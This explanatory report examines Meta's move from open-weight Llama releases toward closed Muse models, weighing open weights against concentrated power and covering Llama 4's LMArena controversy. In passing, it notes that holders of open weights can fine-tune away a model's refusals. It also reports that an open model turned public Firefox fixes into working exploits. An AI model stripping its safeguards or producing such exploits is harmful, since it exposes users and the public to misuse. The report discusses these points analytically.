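# Meta's 2025 turn away from open AI models and its argument against concentrated power

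## What open weights are and how they might spread power

In 2023 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began releasing large AI models called Llama that outsiders could download and run. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later argued that this openness would keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies. In 2025 Meta founded a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs and became more cautious about what it would release. In 2026 it first kept its new Muse models closed, then released some of them but held back the strongest. Was the argument against concentrated power a principle, a business strategy, or both?

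How much Meta gave up when it changed course depends on whether open models spread power, as it had argued. That in turn depends on what a company hands over when it releases a model.

### What a release hands over

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a very long series of calculations. The model's weights are the numbers that determine those calculations. The developer sets them through training, which means adjusting them over an enormous number of examples until the model produces the right outputs. Training is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, since they are only a large file.

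Most leading developers keep that file private. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and outsiders use it through the developer's products or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. The developer sees the requests and can refuse them, change the model or withdraw it.

Once the weights are public, the developer loses most of that control. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, described the change in a 2024 report. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without sending data to its developer, which matters to a hospital or a bank. Anyone can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples to change its behavior, at far less cost than training one from scratch. The developer cannot take the weights back. The French company Mistral AI published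 one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

Open weights also let researchers study how a model produces an answer, while an API shows them only the answer. Researchers can also keep the model they studied. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them.

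An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its licence restricts their use. Many people, including Meta's executives, call such models "open source", but the strict definition of that term is narrower. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition for software, requires that everyone be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

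Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, also has a restrictive licence. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that users must accept a list of forbidden uses, and that a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement before deploying the model in a product.

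### The anti-concentration argument

The argument gets from release to the spread of power in four steps:

1. Release puts the model in many hands.
2. Those who hold it no longer depend on the developer, who cannot cut them off, raise their price or alter the model under them.
3. Rivals can build on it, and users and researchers can check it.
4. So no single company or government holds decisive power over AI.

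Zuckerberg wrote in a July 2024 post, excerpted in LWN's *Zuckerberg* (2024), that openness would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies".

In a scholarly paper, Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights can spread power. The developer of a closed model alone decides what the model will and will not do. As more of what people read and write passes through such models, that gives the developer considerable power, much like that of social media platforms over what their users see. With open weights, a firm or community that dislikes the developer's choices can fine-tune its own copy. Kapoor and colleagues also expect more competition among companies that sell applications, and less risk that a flaw in one model will make thousands of products fail together. One of the paper's 25 authors, Joelle Pineau, worked at Meta; most of the others came from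 universities and nonprofits.

### What stays with the developer

Downloading a model's weights does not give someone the means to run it. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 400 gigabytes, many times the memory of a good home computer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run or fine-tune. Their acknowledgement is somewhat more credible because three of the document's eight contributors work at Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases such models. When Mozilla surveyed developers about what stood in their way with open models, the most common answer, at 27 per cent, was the cost of infrastructure or computing. Smaller models are a partial remedy. By Mozilla's reckoning,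 the best model that fits on a single graphics chip is well behind the leader on a widely used index, scoring 23 points lower, but the best that fits on one server is only ten points behind.

An organisation that cannot afford the machines can rent them, but then it depends on a cloud company instead of the developer. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of the same 2024 report, notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate that market. Nothing obliges them to host a rival's model. This dependence is still milder, because several hosts can serve the same weights. A customer who falls out with one can take the model to another, rather than starting again with a different model as the customer of a closed model must.

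Outsiders can therefore use a model they already have without depending on its developer, but to get a successor they must train it themselves or wait for someone to release one. Releasing a model's weights doesn't give them the training data or chips they would need to train another. NTIA's chapter illustrates the gap in chips with figures from 2024, when Meta expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100s by the end of the year and leading universities had hundreds. Kapoor and colleagues add that open-weight developers get less feedback from users. A company that serves a closed model can collect its users' conversations and corrections to improve the model, whereas the developer of an open-weight model usually never sees what people do with it.

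Meta is unusual because it can release weights and also run the same models in its own apps. Even if it published all its weights, it would still own Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and could use them to offer an assistant to a huge number of people.

Before Meta changed course, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups warned in comments to NTIA that a large developer might profit from outsiders' work on its open models and later withdraw its commitment to openness. The developer would know that the smaller firms it left behind could not afford to compete.

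Open weights let outside researchers attack a model with the tools a criminal would use, look for biases, and compare the developer's claims with what the model does. Without the training data, though, they cannot trace a bias to its source or tell whether a model scored well on a test because it had seen the answers. An auditor who finds a fault can repair a private copy but cannot force the developer to fix the version it serves to everybody else. Outsiders can also examine only the models a company chooses to release this way.

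In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed* (*Nature*, 2024), David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that systems sold as open are often closed in substance, and that openness by itself does not reduce the concentration of power. An earlier version from 2023, which NTIA quotes, gives computing cost as a barrier to reusing even the most thoroughly open systems. It also finds reason for suspicion in the history of open-source software, which some technology companies first fought as a threat and then embraced after finding that they could entrench themselves by setting the standards everyone else built on, while also gaining free labour from volunteers. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that releasing a model with open weights but undisclosed data and private computing power redistributes "an artifact without redistributing the capacity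 to produce or contest it".

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Kapoor and colleagues concede, citing the 2023 version of the critique, that open models are unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply computing power and specialised chips. Their claims concern applications and the behaviour of models, while Widder, Whittaker and West are mostly concerned with who can build the models and on whose machines. Both can be right, and if they are, the fourth step of the argument is too strong, because releasing a model spreads control over how people use it but leaves control over making models largely unchanged.

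NTIA takes both positions in one report. The summary states without qualification that open models take control of the AI market away from a few large developers. In the more careful competition chapter, NTIA expects open weights to help firms that build applications, doubts that they will much affect the makers of advanced models, and warns that they may make the market look more competitive than it is. The chapter's narrower claim is better supported because only the chapter gives reasons.

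Download data provide some evidence of how power has spread among developers of open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Their share then fell steeply, while that of developers outside the top twenty rose from about a fifth to more than half. This looks like the diffusion that the argument for openness predicts. But the paper also finds signs of a new consolidation around two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. Among models less than a year old, China's share of downloads had overtaken that of the United States, at 17.1 per cent against 15.8. The models people downloaded had also become less open, as the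 share with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Downloads are a rough guide to use, and these figures exclude closed models, which cause most of the worry about concentration.

### How far open-weight models trail

The argument so far assumes that open-weight models are capable enough to be worth having. If they were years behind the best model, having one would be a poor defence against whoever controlled the best.

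Open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and looks back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached it. By this measure, the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days when it came out in 2024, so the best American open-weight model is now further behind than Meta's was then.

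Other measures give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. Its *Open-weight models* page also lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months. The lag is longer in computer security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. That summer, the British government's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It is hard to see a steady trend in these estimates. Three to seven months is a fair summary, though Raschka cautions that laboratories may have had stronger models in private for some time before anyone could measure them.

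That gap is probably small for a business choosing a supplier. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the newest open-weight models can do many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. They say this was never true of DeepSeek-R1, the much-publicised model of early 2025. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, were open-weight, by Mozilla's count. A closed developer that raised its prices sharply would lose customers to open-weight models that are nearly as good.

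However, the argument is about decisive power, and a lead of a few months may be enough to gain it. If the danger is that one company gets a capability first and uses its lead to, for example, break into computer systems or speed up its own research, an open model that matches it half a year later comes too late to prevent this. Open weights work well against a company that wants to overcharge, but much less well against one that wants to gain a lead and keep it.

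### Weights that nobody can recall

Open weights free all users from the developer's control, including those with bad intentions. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, but anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing and share the altered copy. The developer will not see this happen and cannot stop it. Tse and colleagues note that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Even a developer who believes in openness therefore has a reason to wait when unsure what a model can do.

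Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what people can already do with a search engine, older software or a closed model whose safeguards they have bypassed. They examined seven studies of misuse and found that six lacked the analysis needed to show any added risk. They provisionally judged the added harm to be considerable and already visible for fake sexual images of real people, but low for finding flaws in software.

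The test has held up better than the second verdict. In October 2026, a team at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, study security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Because its weights are open, criminals could download the same model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, but only if the model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues cite that judgement but omit the condition. They fairly point out, however, that the largest models are too expensive for most would-be attackers to run, as they are for most would-be competitors.

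The lag between open and closed models also affects security. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, their developers can watch for abuse and give defenders a head start on repairs, currently about half a year. An open release that narrows the lag strengthens the case for openness as a check on power, but it also gives defenders less time.

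## 2023 and 2024: Meta's case for releasing Llama

Meta restricted access to the first version of Llama, then spelled LLaMA, which it announced on 24 February 2023 in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the licence ruled out commercial use, and Meta would decide "on a case-by-case basis" who could have the model. Meta said it wanted to share the model because few researchers could afford the computers needed for such work, but it limited access to prevent misuse.

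Outsiders had good reason to want Llama. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times its size, on most tests and could run on a single graphics chip. The largest version was competitive with the best models Google had described in print. Touvron and colleagues trained the models only on publicly available text, which left Meta free to release them.

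The controls lasted about a week. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that someone posted the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on 3 March. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's private AI model. A Meta spokesperson stood by the policy of sharing models with researchers. The company also sent takedown requests, including one telling the code-sharing site GitHub that a user's copy infringed copyright.

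In June two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Zuckerberg. Hawley's office published the letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The senators complained that Meta should have foreseen the leak, and pointed out that LLaMA would write a message posing as someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Yet they accepted much of the case for openness, including that it could help stop "a few select corporations" from dominating the field. They asked whether Meta had any rules for deciding when a model was too capable to publish. Ten months later an interviewer asked Zuckerberg nearly the same question, and he still cited no such rules.

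Meta responded by releasing Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 for almost anyone to download, and this time it allowed commercial use. A BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline suggested that the leak had partly forced Meta to do this. That may be true, but only the older model had leaked, and Meta could have kept Llama 2 private. In its announcement, Meta (2023) pointed to demand, citing more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model.

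Meta also had little to lose by releasing Llama 2, which trailed OpenAI's GPT-4. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best version scored 68.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 86.4 for GPT-4, and 29.9 against 67 on a programming test. Even then, release depended on a safety check, and Meta held back one of the four sizes it had trained because it had not had time to test that version for dangerous behaviour.

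By 2024 the gap had nearly closed. In April Meta released two sizes of Llama 3 while a third, with 405 billion weights, was still in training. That month Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, that the unfinished model was already scoring around 85 on MMLU. Meta released it on 23 July as Llama 3.1 405B, giving away a model that other companies could have charged for.

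### The licence

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* let nearly everyone use, alter and share the model for free. Its best-known exception required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release to ask Meta for permission, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion. A company that passed that threshold after the release kept its rights.

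Fortune (2023) noted that the user threshold was just below Snapchat's 750 million users. Zuckerberg instead told Patel that he had cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon in mind, and wanted a share of the revenue if they resold the model. This explains only part of the clause, which applies to any company with enough users, whether or not it resells the model. A rival social network above the threshold would also need Meta's permission to put Llama in its own app, even free of charge.

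The licence also prohibited using Llama 2, or anything it produced, to improve any other large language model. This was the more serious restriction on the spread of power, because a company could build products on Llama but could not use it to train a competing model and end its dependence on Meta. In *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, Mitchell (2024) found that Meta had dropped the ban by July 2024. Anyone who distributed a model trained on Llama's output now had to put "Llama" at the start of its name. Meta kept the clause about 700 million users, both then and in the *Llama 3.2 Community License*.

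Meta called all of these models open source. The Open Source Initiative objected within days of Llama 2's release. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it cited two requirements of its definition: a licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour. The user limit broke the first. Meta's list of forbidden uses, which included military work, critical infrastructure and regulated drugs, broke the second. The Initiative objected only to the label, not to Meta's wish to hold off competitors. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, praised the licence as Meta's most permissive yet but called the label misinformation, in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*. Meta kept using the term. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Initiative complained that newer versions had added restrictions,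 including one that shut out people in the European Union.

The user limit did little to concentrate power, since it burdened a handful of companies that could afford to train their own models. The Initiative's better point was that people needed Meta's permission to use Llama. Meta wrote the rules, could change them with each new version, and could require anyone who broke them to delete the model.

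### LeCun's warning

When Meta announced Llama 2, it talked about opportunity for small firms and safety through outside testing, but did not mention concentrated power. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made power the central issue that autumn in a public quarrel with other researchers.

On 29 October 2023, in a post that DailyAI quotes, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". He argued that they were attempting regulatory capture by seeking rules that would protect them from competitors, and that researchers who warned of catastrophe were supplying the arguments. If governments regulated open models out of existence, he said, a few companies on the US West Coast and in China would control the AI platforms and therefore "people's entire digital diet". Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do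 more harm than good* (2023) reports that LeCun called this outcome a "catastrophe".

The phrase about diet shows how LeCun's argument differs from an ordinary complaint about monopoly. Like Kapoor and colleagues in 2024, he worried about developers' influence over what people read, which he saw as a danger to democracy and cultural diversity whatever the price of the service. The Decoder describes his alternative as something like Wikipedia, a common platform to which people everywhere contribute. He called the idea that only a few laboratories could be trusted with AI "incredibly arrogant", according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*.

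This is a stronger case than Meta's official one, because it does not rest on openness being good for business. LeCun was not neutral, though. The senators had already pointed out that he considered open models key to Meta's commercial success. Both sides had interests at stake, and The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023) reported that December that technology companies were lobbying hard for rules that suited them. But LeCun has been consistent, and he was still making the case after he left Meta, in a speech at a United Nations event that Belshaw (2026) transcribes in *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

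LeCun's argument has two limits. He directed it at governments that might ban open models, and it applies less to a company that decides to stop releasing them, although the result for the public could be much the same. He also assumed that the models were not very dangerous. In a January 2024 interview with Time, he called the claim that AI could threaten humanity's existence "preposterous". Someone who thinks that risk is higher could share all of LeCun's worries about power and still want some models kept closed.

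### What Meta stood to gain

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for releasing Llama in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", a letter published the day Llama 3.1 was released. He began with the history of Unix. Several large companies had each developed a private version of the operating system, but Linux, which anyone could modify, overtook them. He expected AI to go the same way. He then argued that openness is good for developers, for Meta and for the world.

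The part for developers is a reasonable sales pitch. Zuckerberg lists the usual advantages of open weights, such as privacy and independence from a supplier, and says that running the 405B model costs about half as much as using a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Zuckerberg's main concern for Meta was dependence on a rival. People mostly use Meta's apps on phones whose software Apple or Google controls. In the letter he described building within Apple's limits as a formative experience, and complained about its fees, its arbitrary rules and the features it had blocked. He had been blunter with Patel, saying that the fees annoyed him less than the times Apple refused to let Meta launch something. He worried that if a few companies owned all the good AI models, they could treat everyone who built on them the way Apple had treated Meta.

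That is a good reason for Meta to have its own model, but not to give it away, since a private Llama would free Meta from a rival's veto just as well. Zuckerberg took his argument for releasing it from the history of Unix. If only Meta used Llama, he argued, nobody else would write tools for it, design chips to suit it or work out how to run it cheaply, and it would fall behind.

He had some evidence that this could work. Meta had published the designs of its servers and data centres through the Open Compute Project. Other companies adopted them, suppliers made the parts in larger volumes, and the price came down, which by Zuckerberg's account saved Meta billions of dollars. He told Patel that Meta might spend $100 billion or more on AI over time, so if outsiders made the work 10 per cent more efficient, Meta could save $10 billion. The saving depends on outsiders choosing Llama over other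 open models. But it does not obviously require Meta to release its best model, since many of the tools and tricks people develop for a smaller Llama would also work on a larger one.

Zuckerberg also thought that a release gave away little advantage, because he expected AI to remain so competitive that other companies would always have models about as good. This is plausible for a mid-ranked company and much less so for the leader. Yet in the same letter he predicted that from 2025 Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry. If that had come true, this reason for releasing them would have been much weaker.

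Finally, he wrote, "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". OpenAI and Anthropic charge for their models, so a free model of similar quality takes customers from them. Meta makes its money from advertising and had no comparable income to lose. It did have agreements with the big cloud companies that offered Llama, but Zuckerberg told Patel he did not know how significant the revenue would be.

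Sceptics said in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to "blow open the field" with a free model. This is largely consistent with Zuckerberg's letter. If free models cost Meta nothing and cost its rivals a great deal, Meta gains by releasing them whether or not it cares about openness, and Zuckerberg gave only the more flattering part of the reasoning.

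### What the world stood to gain

In the last part of the letter, Zuckerberg argued that openness would benefit the public by giving more people access to the benefits of AI, keeping power out of a few companies' hands and making the technology safer. Meta also wrote, in a post published alongside the letter, that open source "guards against concentrating power in the hands of a small few", as quoted in Geek News Central's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues That 'Open Source AI' Is The Path Forward* (2024).

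Zuckerberg wrote more about safety than about power. For unintended harm, such as bad medical advice, he argued that the more people can examine a model, the more faults they will find. For deliberate harm, he relied on what he called the balance of power. He accepted that individuals may one day be able to use AI to cause new kinds of damage. But if models are open, he argued, everyone will have roughly the same generation of them, and governments and large institutions will have far more computing power, so they can run more AI than criminals can and stop them. He wrote that Meta already did this on its social networks, where its systems caught attackers who had weaker ones.

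This reasoning is odd in an argument against concentrated power, because it works only if computing power remains unequal, and releasing weights does not change that inequality. Large actors can check small bad ones, but it is much less clear who can check the large actors.

Zuckerberg told Patel that a concentration of AI could be "as dangerous as it being widespread", and that the prospect of an untrustworthy government or company having much stronger AI than anyone else kept him up at night. His remedy was a good open model that became the standard and, in many ways, the leader. When Patel asked how that would stop anybody, Zuckerberg gave the example of computer security, where a defender with stronger AI can find and repair holes before an attacker with weaker AI exploits them. Patel then asked about biological weapons, where having the better AI might not protect people from a virus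 that someone else has already made. "I don't know that everything in the world is like that," Zuckerberg conceded. He suggested leaving some dangerous knowledge out of a model's training, and agreed when Patel objected that anyone with the weights could undo a model's safety training.

Zuckerberg also argued in the letter that closing American models would not keep them from the Chinese government, because its spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive. He said that only start-ups, universities and small businesses would lose access. The first LLaMA's weights soon leaked, which shows how easily weights can get out, although Meta had itself given them to outsiders. A company that guarded its weights closely might be better able to keep them secret.

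Meta's private and public reasons for releasing Llama were most compatible while it was behind its competitors. If countering a dangerous lead requires the leading model to be open, the public gains most from a release when Meta's model is the best available. But that is also when a release gives the most away to competitors. In 2023 Meta didn't have to choose between its own interests and the public's, because it had no lead to give up.

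### What Meta had not promised

Three months before his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg told Patel, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do." In the letter he said Meta was committed to open-source AI, which many readers could have taken as a promise to release every future model openly.

Zuckerberg's first condition was safety. If a model became capable of something qualitatively new and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible, Meta would not release it. When Patel pressed him for an example, Zuckerberg would not name a capability in advance. He said the decision would depend on whether Meta could mitigate a model's bad behaviour, not just on whether there was any, since the company had dealt with plenty of bad behaviour on its social networks. Meta would examine each model, consider what outside researchers had found in earlier ones, and then decide. He was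 optimistic that Meta could keep releasing models for the foreseeable future.

Patel wished that Meta would write down in advance which findings would stop a release, as some other labs had. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risks, but said Meta focused on harms it could already see, such as fraud and violence. Without a written threshold, outsiders had very little to hold Meta to, because they could not tell whether it applied the same safety standard each time it released or withheld a model.

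Other executives had also tied openness to how limited AI still was. In July 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told the BBC that current models were "quite stupid" and fell "far short" of being able to act autonomously, as Fortune (2023) recounts. His argument supported only the release of models with such limited abilities. In the Llama 2 announcement, Meta likewise limited its support for openness to "today's" models or technologies five times. This may only have been legal caution, but a company that meant to release everything did not need the word "today's".

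The second condition was commercial. Patel asked Zuckerberg whether Meta would still release the weights of a model that it had spent $10 billion on and found entirely safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," he replied. He distinguished infrastructure from products. Meta had released server designs and programming tools, but never the code for Instagram. So far he regarded models as infrastructure, which others could share without copying what made Meta's apps distinctive. But "maybe the model ends up being more of the product itself", he said, and in that case Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. He did not think AI had reached this point.

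Zuckerberg had explicitly made the business case, and with it the decision to release, conditional. The argument about concentrated power had no such condition in the letter or in LeCun's posts. In the interview, however, Zuckerberg treated concentration as one danger to weigh against others, and he never said it would outweigh a commercial reason to stay closed.

Even so, Zuckerberg did not sound as though he planned to close Llama. He complained to Patel that investors could not understand why Meta gave its models away, and assumed that openness was a temporary phase before it made them proprietary. He said they reminded him of the Romans before Augustus, who thought of peace only as a short rest before the next attack.

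## January to July 2025: Llama 4 disappoints and Meta builds a new laboratory

Much of what Meta hoped to gain by releasing Llama depended on outsiders choosing it over other open models. In early 2024 they had few alternatives. Zuckerberg told Patel in a second interview in April 2025 that Llama had been the only really innovative open model a year earlier. By the time of that interview, a Chinese company was giving away models that were at least as good as Llama.

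### Competition from DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a start-up backed by a Chinese hedge fund, released its V3 model in late December 2024. The company reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that V3 outperformed every other open model and was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. This takes more computation but gives better results in mathematics and programming. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Its MIT licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the model with almost no conditions. Meta had no reasoning model yet, and its Llama licence still restricted the largest companies and set rules for how others named models trained on Llama's output.

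DeepSeek's low costs caused as much alarm as its results. *Brief analysis* repeats an estimate that V3 cost $5.6 million to train, a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. DeepSeek got the $5.6 million by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours it used by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said this covered only the final training run, not the research and experiments that led up to it. Comparing the figure with a rival's whole budget therefore exaggerates the difference, though V3 was still cheap for its quality.

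The Information reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers in response to DeepSeek. According to The Decoder, two were to work out how DeepSeek trained and ran its models so cheaply, one was to investigate its training data, and one was to look at restructuring Meta's models. Neowin's *Meta creates four 'war rooms' to unravel how DeepSeek is outperforming rivals* adds that Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had warned colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model might beat even the next Llama.

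Zuckerberg was calmer in public. On 29 January he told investors that Meta was "still digesting" some of DeepSeek's new techniques and hoped to adopt them, Fortune (2025) reported. In 2024 he had predicted that Meta would benefit from openness in this way, because outsiders would find cheaper ways to build and run models. But these techniques came from DeepSeek's release, and Meta could have used them even if it had never published a model.

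A strong free model from outside Silicon Valley was good news under the argument against concentrated power. Zuckerberg said it strengthened his belief in open source, but he gave a different reason. He said there would be one open standard for the world, and "for our own national advantage it's important that it's an American standard". That reason concerns which country has power over AI, and it would apply even if a single American company had all of that power.

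Patel questioned whether there would be such a standard at all. He pointed out that a developer who had written software around DeepSeek's model could easily switch to Llama, and asked why it mattered which one people started with. Zuckerberg answered that models carry values that a little fine-tuning does not remove, and that a model with ties to a foreign government might put security holes in the code it writes. Those are reasons to want a trustworthy American model, but they do not explain why the starting choice matters if switching is easy. Patel's objection also weakens Meta's business case. If switching is easy, many of the tools people write for other open models will work with Llama, so Meta gains less from making Llama the standard.

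Patel also asked whether Meta might be content to use other companies' models instead of building Llama, now that several good open ones existed. Zuckerberg replied that Meta needed models built to its own requirements. He was "a little more worried" by the idea that Meta's open releases no longer mattered because other companies were making their own. He thought some companies had opened their models only to compete with Meta and might close them again if Meta stopped releasing open models. He said Google's Android phone software had started out open and become steadily more closed when it had no open competitor.

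This was a good argument for Meta to keep releasing open models, because if it was right, other developers' openness depended partly on Meta's. It has held up poorly so far, since Chinese developers went on releasing strong open models in 2026 while Meta was keeping its new ones closed.

Zuckerberg was less worried about the licence. When Patel contrasted it with DeepSeek's, Zuckerberg said it was reasonable to ask huge companies to talk to Meta first, since Meta was spending billions of dollars on the models. He said he would reconsider if there were many other great options and the licence was putting people off Llama, but he did not think that had happened.

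### Llama 4 and the LMArena ranking

Meta released the first Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. The day before, The Information had reported that Meta repeatedly delayed the launch because the model did worse than expected on technical tests, according to MT Newswires' *Meta Platforms Plans to Debut Llama 4 AI Model in April* (2025). The same report said Meta planned to offer businesses a Llama API as part of an effort to sell the technology. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg had said Meta could be open partly because it was not interested in selling access.

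*The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025) introduced two models for download: Scout, with 109 billion weights, and Maverick, with 400 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their weights for each piece of text and so take less computation to run. DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, but it uses 37 billion weights at a time, compared with Maverick's 17 billion. Meta said that Maverick beat GPT-4o on a broad range of tests and roughly matched the latest V3 in reasoning and programming.

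Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta and DeepSeek were "in the same ballpark" on text, that Llama was cheaper for its quality, and that it could handle images, which DeepSeek's free models could not. He acknowledged that Meta could not yet compare itself with R1, DeepSeek's best model, because Meta had not released its own reasoning model.

Meta also advertised Maverick's score of 1417 on LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, which was then the most influential public ranking of chatbots. Visitors to the site type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, giving more credit for beating a strong model than a weak one. The score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Digital Watch reported in *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

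The score belonged to what Meta described as an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which differed from the version it had released. Users soon noticed that the downloadable model did not give the same chatty answers full of emoji. On 8 April LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge for themselves, changed its rules and added the downloadable version to the ranking. That version came about 32nd, below older rival models, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

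Meta replied that it tried out many versions of its models. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes, despite its title, that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. Meta therefore did not break the rules, but it still misled readers, who could not tell from the word "experimental" that the model they were about to download would do much worse.

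Zuckerberg was more candid, telling Patel that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could get near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. He thought many rankings were easy to game and said that chasing them had led Meta astray, so it now relied on what users of its own assistant valued. This is a sensible view of rankings, but Meta had put the LMArena score among the main points of its announcement that same month.

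*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 models on LMArena in the month or so before the launch. The site let some companies do this and publish only the scores they liked. That biases the ranking even if nobody tunes a model to please voters, because every score depends partly on luck, and a company that picks the best of many scores tends to pick a lucky one. If 27 equally good models differed only by chance, the top score would on average be too high by about twice the typical error in a single score. Zuckerberg's account suggests that tuning mattered more than luck in Maverick's case.

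Only a few companies, chiefly Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, made much use of private testing, so on this site at least, Meta had a privilege that most smaller developers of open models lacked. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's contests, which developers can use to improve their models, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. They disclose that eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a company that had submitted its own open-weight models and felt disadvantaged.

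Yann LeCun went further in January 2026, as he was leaving Meta to found a company. According to The Decoder, he told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. LeCun was leaving on poor terms, but he had been Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the tests, and his account fits what LMArena had found. Windows Central reported that he blamed Zuckerberg for pushing the developers to move too fast. He also said that Zuckerberg was furious, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group.

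Open weights helped expose the problem. Meta had put Maverick on Hugging Face, so LMArena could rank the public version, and Meta could not quietly improve that copy first.

### Behemoth

Meta had announced a third model, Behemoth, alongside Scout and Maverick but had not released it. Behemoth had nearly two trillion weights and was still in training, but Meta was already using it to teach the smaller models through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Zuckerberg told Patel that a distilled model could keep perhaps 90 to 95 per cent of the larger model's intelligence at a tenth of the size. He expected few people to run Behemoth itself and thought its whole value lay in distillation.

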